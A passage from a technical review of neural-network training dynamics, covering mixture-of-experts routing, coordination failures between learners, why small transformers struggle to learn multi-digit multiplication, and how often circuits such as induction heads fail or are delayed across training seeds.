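| Ahrac and colleagues | Bias only | 1.08 | 15.01 |
| Ahrac and colleagues | Running averages and bias | 1.04 | 15.40 |

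The two studies used different data and models, so their perplexities can be compared only within each study. The last row suggests that the router can do most of its work without a gradient from the loss. Removing that gradient also removes the push against weak experts, but perplexity is 2.6 per cent higher than with the bias-only method.

Ahrac and colleagues also found that, as a side effect, the balancing loss pulls the experts' router weights towards a common direction, because it sends a gradient from every token to every expert's router weights. In the three layers they examined, the average cosine between two experts' router weights was about 0.6 with the balancing loss and between 0.13 and 0.32 with the bias alone.

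Researchers disagree on whether the bias is enough on its own. The 2024 paper reports that the bias gave better balance and performance than a balancing loss in models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. According to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), DeepSeek found that models trained with the bias alone did worse than those trained with a balancing loss, and that combining the bias with a weak balancing loss worked best.

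None of these methods gives the router information about which expert would have been better. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) makes this point about balancing losses, which depend on the router's scores and the experts' loads but not on what an unselected expert would have produced. Balancing gives the weaker experts training, but the router still has to learn which expert is better from the ordinary gradient.

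### How often a random partner does harm

In the parity and hidden-direction tasks, a random partner was mostly harmless. A simple calculation shows why experts are different. Suppose the network's output still lacks a correction *r*, and an untrained component adds a random output *v* with weight *p*. The squared error is

½|r − pv|² = ½|r|² − p r·v + ½p²|v|².

If *r* and *v* both have length 1 and their cosine is *m*, gradient descent changes *p* at the rate *m* − *p*. The *m* term can have either sign, but the −*p* term always lowers a positive weight, because random output adds error.

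For a random *v* in 10,000 dimensions, *m* is typically about 0.01 in size. If *p* starts at zero, half of random components are pushed up and half are pushed down. If it starts at 0.005, about 69 per cent are pushed down, and at 0.25 practically all of them are. A random partner therefore usually does harm if it starts with a substantial weight, but has almost no effect if it starts with a tiny one. ControlNet's zero convolutions avoid the harm by starting at exactly zero, whereas four equally weighted experts start at 0.25 each.

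A free output weight can also become negative, which makes a component useful even if its output has the wrong sign. Softmax rules this out for a router by keeping its weights positive. The weights also have to add up to 1, so whether training raises or lowers an expert's score depends on how the expert compares with the others the router selected. Unless all the selected experts are equally useful for a token, the gradient lowers at least one of their scores.

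Adding experts makes it more likely that some survive, but it doesn't protect any particular one. In Shazeer and colleagues' unbalanced model, a large number of experts were wasted. Extra width helps more when any of many similar components would work than when a circuit needs one specific pair.

### The climbing game

A small game shows the same effect with two learners and no neural network. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied pairs of learners that repeatedly choose an action at the same time and receive the same reward. In their climbing game, learner A chooses a column and learner B a row:

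| | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| b1 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| b2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint outcome is a0 with b0, worth 11. But if B chooses at random, a0 earns an average of (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, compared with about −7.7 for a1 and 3.7 for a2, so A moves towards a2. If A chooses at random, B's averages are about −6.3 for b0, −5.7 for b1 and 1.7 for b2, so B moves towards b2.

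Claus and Boutilier's learners estimated the value of each action from experience and increasingly chose the better ones. They first settled on a2 and b2, worth 5. B then found that b1 earned 6 while A played a2, and A found that a1 earned 7 while B played b1. They stayed there because neither could gain by changing alone. To reach the best pair, worth 11, both would have to change at once. If only one switched to its half of that pair, both would lose 30.

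If A instead adjusted softmax scores by gradient ascent on the expected reward, the gradient for each score would be the action's probability times its average reward minus the overall average, with the subtraction done first. The router's gradient has the same form. When both learners choose at random, the overall average is −3.4 and the gradient for a0's score is −0.96. If B split its other choices equally between b1 and b2, it would have to choose b0 more than about 65 per cent of the time for a0 to become A's best choice.

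The size of the penalty for mismatched actions determines whether an untrained partner makes the best actions look worse than a safe one. In a second game, two different pairs of matching actions earn 10, mixing those pairs earns a penalty *k*, a safe pair earns 2, and all other combinations earn nothing. Against a random partner, an action from one of the best pairs averages (10 + *k*)/3 and the safe action averages 2/3, so the best actions look worse once *k* is below −8. Claus and Boutilier found that larger penalties made the learners less likely to reach 10, and that a penalty of −100 made them practically certain to settle for the safe pair.

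More random exploration does not solve the climbing game. If B mostly plays b1 but sometimes picks one of its three actions at random, the average reward for a0 rises from −30 towards −6.3 as B explores more, but never exceeds the average for a2. Exploration helps if it is optimistic, meaning that a learner judges an action partly by the best reward it could bring with a cooperative partner. In the second game with *k* = −10, ordinary exploration sometimes ended at a reward of 10 and sometimes at 2. Optimism alone did badly because the learners could not coordinate on one of the two best pairs. When each learner also considered how likely its partner was to choose the matching action, they reached 10 every time.

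These optimistic methods require each learner to observe its partner's actions and store the reward for every combination of actions. Plain gradient descent doesn't store these rewards.

### When learners choose their own data

In the climbing game, the opposing push lasts until the partner changes. In other cases it ends by itself, but only after doing damage. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) reports such a case in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and strengthens those that earn a reward. The system learns only from the actions it tries, so if it rarely chooses the right action, it gets little data on that action.

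Their smallest example has two situations and two actions, with a different action correct in each. The system has a separate weight for each situation and a shared bias that favours one action in both. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations, and let u₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) and u₂ = J₂(1 − J₂). Under the average gradient,

dJ₁/dt = u₁(2u₁ − u₂),

with the corresponding equation for J₂. The term −u₂ comes from the shared bias, which learning in the second situation moves the wrong way for the first.

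If J₁ starts at 0.05 and J₂ at 0.2, then u₂ is more than twice u₁, and J₁ falls until it reaches about 0.008, when J₂ is about 0.98. The push on J₁ then turns positive because there is little left to learn in the second situation. But J₁ now grows roughly in proportion to its own square, so at a sixth of its original size it takes about six times as long to grow.

Schaul and colleagues show that if low-performance starting points are spread evenly over all ratios of J₁ to J₂, more than half lie in regions where one skill grows and the other shrinks. In their simulations from low initial performance, 20 per cent of runs passed through a plateau where progress slowed to 0.00001 or less per unit of time. With eight situations, the system learned most of them one after another, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

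Exploration works here, unlike in the climbing game, because the right action earns its reward without help from a partner. When the system chose its actions uniformly at random during training, the long plateaus disappeared, and making even 10 per cent of actions random keeps the learning signal above zero when performance is at its lowest. Training a separate network for each situation also removed the plateaus, as did supervised learning, in which the system is given the correct action. Schaul and colleagues caution that many complex reinforcement learning systems show no visible plateaus, possibly because common training techniques already reduce the problem.

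### When the data set the sign

The training data can also determine which of two competing mechanisms the gradient opposes. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to decide which points in a network of links are connected by a path. In a simplified transformer, they split each layer's weights into a local channel and a global one. The local channel combines information from linked points, so *L* layers can follow paths of up to 3ᴸ links. The global channel ignores paths and predicts that two points are connected if both have many links, a shortcut that often works on random graphs.

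The push on the global channel is proportional to

Σ D(1 − φ)/φ over connected pairs − Σ D over unconnected pairs,

averaged over the training graphs. Here φ is the probability that the model gives to a connection, and *D* is how much strengthening the channel would raise the pair's score. A connected pair counts with a factor of 9 when φ is 0.1, but only 0.01 when φ is 0.99. Early in training, the first sum is therefore large and the shortcut grows. Once the model predicts the easy connections confidently, the false connections in the second sum can outweigh it, and the push changes sign.

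If the local channel can follow every path in most training graphs, the gradient can then push the global channel to zero, leaving the general algorithm in the local channel. Connected pairs too far apart for the local channel to reach have the opposite effect, because their φ stays low and they keep strengthening the shortcut in the global channel. In this analysis, the gradient never opposes the local channel while the global channel is zero, so the harm from long paths comes from strengthening the global channel. The proofs assume non-negative weights and a symmetry between points that held approximately in trained models.

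In experiments with a one-layer model, the global channel's share of the weights rose for about the first 200 of 10,000 steps and then fell. When Ye and colleagues removed graphs with paths longer than three links, the local channel's share rose to nearly 100 per cent. The same remedy worked for standard two-layer transformers, which can follow paths of up to nine links. Trained on unrestricted random graphs of 20 points, they were almost perfect on similar graphs but failed on nearly all graphs made of two separate chains of ten points. When trained only on graphs within the nine-link limit, they also solved the chains.

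The restriction can also be too strict. One-layer models that never saw a path longer than two links learned to handle two links but not three, although they were capable of handling three. A few overlong paths did no harm, as long as the local channel kept more than roughly 90 per cent of the weights' total squared size.

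## Four-digit multiplication: a circuit ordinary training does not build

In the graph task, the right training examples let gradient descent build a general algorithm. Long multiplication is a harder test, because small transformers that could represent the necessary circuit have repeatedly failed to learn it. The network reads two four-digit numbers and has to write their product without intermediate steps.

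### Why the middle digits need so much at once

Number the digits from the right, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units digits of the two factors and c₀ is the units digit of the product. Long multiplication adds up the products in each column and passes on a carry:

sₖ = sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k,  tₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁,

cₖ = tₖ mod 10,  rₖ = tₖ/10, rounded down.

For 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, the columns are:

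| | c₇ | c₆ | c₅ | c₄ | c₃ | c₂ | c₁ | c₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products in the column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Their sum, sₖ | 0 | 40 | 15 | 23 | 48 | 18 | 16 | 5 |
| Carry from the right | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Running sum, tₖ | 4 | 41 | 17 | 27 | 49 | 19 | 16 | 5 |
| Answer digit | 4 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 5 |

The units digit depends on one product. c₃ depends on ten and c₄ on 13, counting the products that contribute to their carries. In principle c₇ depends on all 16, but the leading digits of the factors nearly always determine it. Any number from 8300 to 8399 times any number from 5000 to 5099 lies between 41.5 and 42.9 million, so c₇ is 4 whatever the other digits are. The leading digits don't determine a middle digit in this way, because a change in any of its products can change it completely.

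A partly built circuit still helps a little. A product of two random digits is even three times out of four, since it is odd only when both digits are odd. A model that knows the carry into c₃ and three of the column's four products can therefore tell whether c₃ is even or odd 75 per cent of the time. With two products it is right 62.5 per cent of the time, with one 56 per cent, and with none 53 per cent. The first product adds about 3 percentage points and the last adds 25. When the task is to compute the parity of random bits, by contrast, a model missing one bit does no better than chance.

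These figures assume that the carry is exactly right. The carry into c₃ can be anything from 0 to 26, and a model that ignores it predicts whether c₃ is even or odd little better than chance, even with all four products. Writing the answer from the units digit upwards makes the carry easier to find, because the model has already written c₂. If its estimate of t₂ is off by less than 5, c₂ determines the exact value of t₂, and therefore the carry.

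### A network that can hold the circuit

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a transformer from random weights on 80,800 multiplications with the digits in reverse order. The model had two layers with four attention heads each, and it got only about 1 per cent of the products fully right on both training and new examples. Accuracy stopped improving after 13 passes through the data and was the same after 60. A model with 12 layers of eight heads each did no better.

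The same small network reached 100 per cent within 13 passes when the training text at first included the written steps of long multiplication and the training program then removed them eight tokens at a time. The finished model writes only the answer. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced this method.

Two layers are therefore enough to hold the circuit. By the end of training, the successful model was also being trained on only questions and answers, like the model that failed. So ordinary training preserves the circuit once it exists, and the difficulty is in forming it.

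Bai and colleagues partly worked out how the successful model multiplies. Heads in the first layer attend to pairs of digits, one from each factor, and store information about their product at the current position. Heads in the second layer then collect the products needed for the next answer digit. For c₂, they read a₂b₀ from the position of b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂ from the position of b₂, and two of the products that contribute to the carry from the position of c₀. Storing a product at a position helps only if a later head reads it there, and vice versa. Previous-token heads and induction heads depend on each other in the same way, but a middle digit of the answer needs many such interdependent pairs at once.

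The model that failed had no such structure. When Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time, the model's middle answer digits did not respond to many of the input digits that determine their correct values. When they used a linear formula to estimate the running sum tₖ from the second layer, the error was much larger than in the successful model.

### Which digits get stuck

Bai and colleagues recorded the loss and gradient size for each answer digit. Under ordinary training, the losses on c₀, c₁ and c₇ fell to near zero almost at once, and their gradients shrank too. The model learned c₂ later. It never learned c₃, c₄, c₅ or c₆, although by then only these digits still produced sizeable gradients.

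The model got about 81 per cent of individual digits right, whereas getting four digits right and guessing the other four at random would give 55 per cent. So the model got stuck at a partial solution, in which it guesses the middle digits better than chance but does not compute them.

Because the middle digits kept producing gradients, these measurements rule out the simplest kind of zero gradient, which LoRA has when both matrices start at zero. But gradients that are large on individual batches can still cancel over the whole data set, so their size does not show whether the population gradient points in a useful direction.

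Bai and colleagues conclude that the model is in a local minimum of the loss. The flat loss is consistent with this, but also with a weak gradient hidden by batch noise. In both cases, the gradients from single batches would remain large while the loss hardly changed. To tell the two apart, one could average the gradient over all 80,800 examples, measure the curvature of the loss, or change the amount of noise, as Sahasrabudhe did on another plateau. Bai and colleagues report none of these tests.

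A long plateau with a partial solution does not prove that a model is stuck in a local minimum. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) describes a transformer learning to add numbers of up to four digits. During the plateau it could already predict the leading digit of the sum, and then it abruptly learned the rest. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* says the multiplication model stays stuck "no matter how long it trains", but this goes beyond the evidence, since the longest reported run was 60 passes through the training data, or about 5 million examples counting repeats.

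Solving the outer digits first does not seem to trap the model. Bai and colleagues retrained the two-layer network with an extra loss that rewarded two second-layer heads for encoding the running sum. It reached 99 per cent accuracy without seeing written steps. Like the ordinarily trained model, it learned c₀, c₁ and c₇ first. It then learned c₂, c₃, c₄ and c₆, and finally c₅. The extra loss could have removed a local minimum, so this run does not rule out that ordinary training gets stuck in one. It does show that the model can get from the outer digits to the middle ones when the loss directly rewards encoding the running sum.

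The individual steps are also easy to learn when training supplies their results. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency* (Wei, 2026) laid out binary long multiplication on a grid and trained networks to predict the grid after one more step. A network with 321 parameters learned this in about 4,000 training steps and then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without error. A small transformer also predicted single steps perfectly but failed when it had to repeat them on larger numbers. Wei argues that the dependence on distant digits comes from writing the numbers in a line, not from multiplication itself. The experiment does not show how a network would find the steps from answers alone.

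A weak gradient explains these results at least as well as a local minimum. If a weak gradient is the right explanation, training should succeed once the data make some parts of the circuit useful before the others exist.

### Easy examples as a staircase

Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, had already come close to testing this. They trained a 12-layer transformer from random weights on 300,000 multiplications for 300 passes, without written intermediate steps. They padded factors of different lengths with leading zeros to make them all the same length. The model wrote the product starting with the units digit.

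When one factor is 0007, every column contains at most one product that isn't zero, and the carry is never more than 6. A model can learn to multiply two digits and pass on a carry from such examples, without having to find the other products at the same time. Shen and colleagues varied how often one-digit factors occurred in data with factors of up to ten digits:

| Examples with a one-digit factor | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits | 6 × 6 digits | 10 × 10 digits |
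|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| About 4% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 0% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three training sets had nearly the same number of four-digit pairs, roughly 3,400 to 3,700, so the four per cent of easy examples made the difference between complete failure and complete success on four-digit factors. This is the staircase effect from the parity experiments. Bai and colleagues followed the set-up of Deng and colleagues, whose data contain only full four-digit numbers and so lack these easy cases.

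Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, found the same on five-digit factors. A single-layer model always got the units digit right but was at chance, about 10 per cent, on the middle digits. A deeper model that wrote its answers in reverse got 8.7 per cent of the products right. Adding more multipliers with only one nonzero digit to its training data raised this to 99.9 per cent. Too many easy examples lowered accuracy, because the model then saw too few hard ones.

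A later version of this work, *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026), attributes 99.9 per cent accuracy to depth and reversed digits alone and does not mention easy examples. The 2024 paper reports the same figure for its 12-layer model, but its direct comparison shows that depth and reversal achieved little without the easy examples. The newer figure is therefore weak evidence that depth and reversal are enough.

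### Longer training, more data and other formats

More data and longer training have not been enough by themselves. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer from random weights on a million multiplications. They padded the factors with zeros and oversampled products with many carries, which are rare in a random sample. The model wrote the leading digit first. After 200,000 steps, which covered about five times as many examples as Bai and colleagues' longest run, it got only 1 per cent right and had not learned the middle digits.

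With a space token between neighbouring digits, the same model reached 89 per cent in half as many steps, and two more runs from different random starts reached 80 and 78 per cent. The model learned the digits from the outside in, with c₃ and c₄ last, and most of its remaining errors were off by one.

Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the space gives the network a position used only to compute the next digit. Without it, the same position has to represent one digit while predicting another. When they copied the internal state at the space before c₃ from one example to another, the answer digit usually changed to match the source example's carry, which confirmed that the model uses these positions. However, the spaces also give the network more positions to compute in and may help it line up the digits, and the experiment does not separate these effects. The version without spaces was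 also run only once.

The results on four-digit factors, all without written steps, are:

| Study | Starting weights | Training examples | Format | Products fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Random | 80,800 | Reversed | 1% |
| Deng and colleagues | Pretrained | 808,000 | Reversed | 29% |
| Shen and colleagues | Random | 300,000, mixed lengths | Plain | 8% |
| Shen and colleagues | Random | 300,000, mixed lengths | Reversed | 28% |
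| Shen and colleagues | Random | 300,000, mixed lengths | Padded | 73% |
| Shen and colleagues | Random | 300,000, mixed lengths | Padded and reversed | 100% |
| Satariyan and colleagues | Random | 1 million | Padded | 1% |
| Satariyan and colleagues | Random | 1 million | Padded, with spaces | 89% |

The studies differ in model size and length of training, so comparisons are safest within a study. In Shen and colleagues' runs, easy examples alone helped little. They helped far more with padding, probably because padding puts each digit in the same place in easy and hard problems, so the parts the model learns on easy problems also work on hard ones. A better way of encoding positions can apparently replace padding. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) reports near-perfect accuracy on factors of up to 15 digits without padding, using a transformer that applies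 the same layers repeatedly.

The failure that Bai and colleagues documented still holds for their set-up, in which a model learns only from full four-digit problems and their answers, but it does not extend to all models trained from scratch. Shen and colleagues' transformer started from random weights and learned four-digit multiplication perfectly without written steps in its training data. We don't know whether Bai and colleagues' model would also learn it after thousands of passes instead of 60.

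## Waiting times and failed runs in language models

The multiplication model that Bai and colleagues could not train is an unusual case, because researchers seldom write about circuits that did not form. They usually find a circuit in a trained network and then ask how it got there. Researchers cannot tell from circuits found this way how often coordination barriers stop training, because the sample leaves out the failures. If they looked only at runs that contain a particular pair of heads, they could not tell whether the pair forms in every run or in one out of five.

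*Position* (2026) points out that researchers who find a circuit in one model typically do not know whether it exists in the same model trained from another random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, since most exist to serve particular research or commercial interests.

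Studies with many runs often also select among them. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) screened 1,000 runs on one task and analysed the first 30 that met its criteria. On a second task, the criteria excluded runs whose test accuracy dipped on the way up, and 24 of 508 runs qualified. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) excluded 10 of 30 seeds from an estimate because a formula fitted them poorly or they did not generalise in time. This selection makes sense for studying how a transition unfolds, but it removes runs needed to estimate a failure rate.

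### Counting the runs that fail

To measure a failure rate, researchers have to choose the target before training, train from many seeds and count every run. With only a few seeds, they can miss a high failure rate. If a circuit failed to form in 26 per cent of runs, ten runs in a row would still succeed one time in twenty. Three runs would all succeed equally often if the failure rate were 63 per cent.

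Runs that stop before the circuit forms also help to estimate the waiting time. Suppose that ten runs last up to 10,000 steps, that five form the circuit after 4,000 steps on average, and that the other five stop without forming it. The successful runs alone give an average wait of 4,000 steps. But if the chance of success is the same at every step, the best estimate is the total of 70,000 steps divided by the five successes, or 14,000. Dong checked the effect of unfinished runs by doubling the training time. Medians based only on finished runs had been 15 to 19 per cent too low, while medians that counted the unfinished runs as late exactly matched those from the longer experiments.

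Small comparisons can also suggest barriers that do not exist. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with about 12,000 parameters to compute (ab + cd) mod 10. None of ten seeds succeeded when the training set contained about 8 per cent of all possible inputs, which looked like a limit of the model, but all five seeds succeeded when it contained 40 per cent. Changing the number of processor threads, which affects only the order of additions and therefore the rounding, reversed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds but had no detectable effect on the overall success rate.

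### What the spread of waiting times reveals

If a weak gradient builds a circuit, every run makes steady progress, so waiting times should be similar across runs. If the last parts have to form together in one rare chance event, a run that has waited 10,000 steps is no closer to success than a new one. Such waiting times are memoryless and follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean.

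Random starting weights complicate the comparison, because they make waits differ even without batch noise. Suppose that a run starts with an overlap of the right sign, drawn from a normal distribution with a typical size of 0.01, and then follows the population gradient. For a product of two parts, the wait depends on the logarithm of the starting overlap, so its standard deviation is only about 21 per cent of its mean. For three parts, the wait is roughly inversely proportional to the starting overlap, and a few runs take extremely long:

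| How the circuit forms | Waits under a tenth of the median | Over twice the median | Over ten times the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak gradient, two parts | Practically none | 0.4% | Practically none |
| Weak gradient, three parts | Practically none | 26% | 5% |
| Rare chance event | 7% | 25% | 0.1% |

Slow runs are therefore poor evidence of a chance event. Very fast runs are better, because only a chance event lets a run finish almost at once. Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million parity runs, which is evidence against a chance event in that case.

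The evidence from smaller data sets is mixed. Ootani's ten networks, trained on addition modulo 10, generalised between about epochs 320 and 760. Ten exponentially distributed waiting times would almost never all fall in so narrow a range unless a long minimum wait came first. In Sahasrabudhe's selector task, the standard deviation of the waiting time was between 22 and 71 per cent of the mean, depending on the setting. Each figure comes from three seeds, and the table omits settings in which any seed failed to finish within 50,000 steps, so the true spread may be larger.

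### Waiting for the missing parts

Dong, an independent researcher, makes the most detailed case for rare chance events. Dong's main task is a version of sparse parity for small two-layer transformers. Each sequence contains random bits and occasional queries, and the answer to a query is the parity of *K* bits at fixed positions in a short window before it. Dong proves that a partial set of parts gives no benefit on this task either.

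This proof does not rule out a weak gradient. Barak and colleagues found such a gradient in ordinary sparse parity, where partial sets are just as useless. Dong accepts that either a steady signal or a chance event could build the circuit, and uses waiting times to distinguish between the two.

Dong tested whether the wait depends on the size of a circuit or on how much of it is missing. Dong first taught networks some of the parts, one at a time, and then timed the full task. With three parts missing, the median wait was 4,550 steps for a three-part circuit, 6,225 for a four-part circuit and 5,412 for a five-part circuit. When networks started from nothing, the wait rose about 13-fold from the smallest circuits to the largest. The medians are rough, since all three error ranges span at least 1,275 to 8,050 steps.

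The leap theory of Abbe and colleagues predicts the same dependence on the number of missing parts without assuming any rare event. The experiment therefore supports the idea that the number of missing parts matters, but it does not show how training finds them.

The distribution of waiting times is more informative, though it comes from a different task, in which some tokens equal the sum, modulo 64, of the *K* tokens before them. Dong ran 60 seeds per setting. The standard deviation of the waiting time was 7 per cent of the mean in the easiest setting. It rose as the task became harder, reaching about 90 per cent in the two hardest settings, close to the 100 per cent of a memoryless wait. Doubling the number of attention heads cut the wait by more than half in the hard settings, as one would expect if the heads searched independently, but made no difference in the easy ones.

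The figure of 90 per cent allows for a minimum wait, so it leaves out the early part of the distribution, which best separates the two explanations. Steady progress followed by a chance event would also fit that figure. In earlier work that Dong cites, training on the full data set at every step gave waits with a standard deviation of only about 11 per cent of the mean. At least in that setting, batch noise made the waits irregular, but the circuits formed without it, so they must have had a gradient to follow.

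The sums also had a shortcut. When two neighbouring tokens both follow the rule, the second equals twice the first minus the token *K* + 1 places back. A network using this shortcut needs only two earlier tokens, however large *K* is. The networks learned it when *K* was 3 or more. Waits were 300 steps for *K* = 2 and 1,738 for *K* = 3, but fell to between 938 and 1,175 for larger *K*. Dong therefore withdrew the estimate of how much each extra part lengthens the wait in this task. In the parity task, which has no such shortcut, one extra part made the wait more than 11 times as long.

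The theory behind the chance-event account also depends on an unproved assumption called mixing. Roughly, this means that training wanders enough before the circuit forms that the network's state no longer depends on where it started. Memoryless waits are consistent with mixing but do not prove it. In the parity networks of Barak and colleagues, the starting weights largely determined the wait, so mixing probably fails in some networks of this kind.

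### Timing and ablation in Pythia and OLMo

Dong studied real language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia and OLMo, two openly released families with many checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). In five Pythia models, the induction head appeared at about 1.24 times the step at which the previous-token head appeared. Dong then kept this ratio fixed and used it to predict when induction heads would appear in six more Pythia models. The median error was 5 per cent, and no error exceeded 25 per cent. Five of these six models were versions trained on deduplicated text, so the test was less varied than it sounds, but a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model had almost exactly the same ratio.

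Timing this regular is hard to explain if the waits for both heads are memoryless. If the two arrival times were exponential and independent, only about one model in eight would come within 25 per cent of the predicted ratio. The interval between the two heads, about a fifth of the total wait, could still depend on chance.

Dong also estimates that each missing part multiplies the wait by only about 1.26 in Pythia, compared with more than 11 in the parity task. Dong concludes that "real circuit formation is not a blind combinatorial search at all". On this account, parts that are useful alone form early and leave only a small joint step for later. This is close to the staircase explanation, and it implies that the parity task is a poor model of waiting times in language models.

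Evidence for the joint step comes from ablation, or switching off one component of a finished circuit. In 32 cases, across three model sizes and a range of abilities, removing one necessary head left a median of 17 per cent of the ability. If the parts had contributed equally, between 50 and 83 per cent would have remained. Removing a random other head had no effect.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Dong counts a head as a part only if removing it destroys the ability, so the large drop is partly a result of how the heads were selected. A finished circuit may also depend on a head more than the half-formed circuit did, since later layers have adapted to the head's output. By the end of training, no single head was necessary for copying in the 410-million- and 1-billion-parameter models, because other heads could do the same job.

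### Runs that split into two groups

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models from 80 to 250 random seeds in most settings and examined the whole distribution of results. In one task, they trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. As models grew, the share of successful runs generally rose gradually, even where the most common result jumped from failure to success. In a counting task, about a quarter of the two-layer networks failed.

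These failures may not be coordination barriers. The networks had learned the lengths they were trained on, so those that failed on longer inputs had found another solution that also fitted the training data. The two solutions are easier to identify in a grammar task where every training question fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler wrong one. Most six-layer models learned the correct rule, but some of the 80 seeds led to the wrong one. Once either rule has lowered the training loss, little gradient remains to build the other.

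A third experiment is closer to joint formation. Zhao and colleagues took the trained language model Qwen2.5-0.5B and replaced the weights of its last attention layer and output layer with random ones. They then trained it on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions, so the two new layers had to learn to work together. When questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most of the 80 runs scored near zero. With 10 per cent questions, some runs stayed near zero while others scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing among four valid answers. With more than 20 per cent questions, all 80 runs scored around that level or higher. A model three times as large consistently scored around that level or higher with 10 per cent questions.

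Runs can end training in two groups, one with high scores and one with low, even if every run would eventually succeed. Suppose that the wait before accuracy rises averages 10,000 steps, with a standard deviation of 1,000, and that accuracy then goes from 0 to 100 per cent within 100 steps. If all runs stop at step 10,000, about half score 0 and half score 100, with about 4 per cent in between. By step 13,000, nearly all would have succeeded. Zhao and colleagues gave every run in a setting the same amount of training, so the low group in the Qwen experiment may include runs that would have succeeded with more training.

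Dong found a similar dependence on the training mixture. In a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, induction formed in none of 12 runs when passages of repeated tokens made up 26 per cent or less of the data, but in four of five runs at 28 per cent. Dong proposes that below a threshold, learning from the other text breaks down the half-formed circuit faster than learning from the repeats builds it. If so, the circuit faces an opposing gradient.

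A test in small networks supports this. When Dong removed the relevant data entirely, finished circuits fell to chance level within 200 steps. But near the threshold, some of these networks formed the circuit within 7,000 steps, while others took 83,000 to 159,000. Some runs that look permanently stuck may therefore just be very slow.

### Fifty pretraining runs

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten runs of the Pythia language model at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs at each size used different seeds, which changed the starting weights and the composition of the batches, and each run lasted 143,000 steps. Average accuracy was similar across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both 410-million-parameter models whose loss suddenly spiked.

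They also divided each run into phases, using statistics of the weights such as their overall size. The second change of phase came at the following steps, leaving out the two unusual runs:

| Parameters | Average step | Standard deviation | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 38,000 | 3,500 | 9% |
| 31 million | 42,000 | 2,600 | 6% |
| 70 million | 28,000 | 3,100 | 11% |
| 160 million | 18,000 | 800 | 4% |
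| 410 million | 35,000 | 24,100 | 69% |

At the four smaller sizes, the timing was far more regular than a memoryless wait would be. But these phases describe the whole network, and all runs used the same learning-rate schedule, which may have made their timing similar. Individual abilities could still differ between runs. On multiple-choice questions, models with different seeds agreed only moderately on their answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

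In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested individual abilities in the same family of runs. In one test, the model reads a string, then the same string without its last token, and has to supply that token. All ten models succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters, but at smaller sizes some seeds never did. The step at which a model first succeeded varied widely between seeds, though larger models succeeded earlier on average.

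Success came abruptly, together with new attention patterns. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint and imposed them on the checkpoint before it, which then recovered most of the missing performance. Much of the machinery needed to use these patterns must therefore have developed before the patterns themselves. In a synthetic task where each output was the parity of 8 of 16 bits, a transformer made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but learned the task in under 1,000 when the researchers biased its attention towards the right bits.

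Testing on a single string probably makes the timing look more random than it is. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same model often learned different strings at different steps. A single-string test also makes success look more complete than it is, since only seven of the ten 410-million-parameter models appear in a further analysis that required success on every string.

The fixed ratio of 1.24 is compatible with random timing, although Dong presents it as a counterexample. One head's arrival can be predicted from another's even if that other arrival is itself unpredictable. Dong also compared different models, not many seeds of one model. Aoyama and colleagues did compare seeds, and found that induction heads arrived at nearly the same step each time. Some of the variation in the repetition test may therefore arise after the heads exist, while the model is still learning to apply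 them to a particular string.

The many-seed studies support Dong's claims that single abilities often appear abruptly and that larger models acquire them more reliably. They give less support to the idea that rare chance events are the usual cause. The phases in the smaller Pythia models and the appearance of induction heads are too regular to fit that explanation, and the scattered results for individual abilities could come from different starting weights as easily as from lucky batches.

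### Circuits that can no longer form

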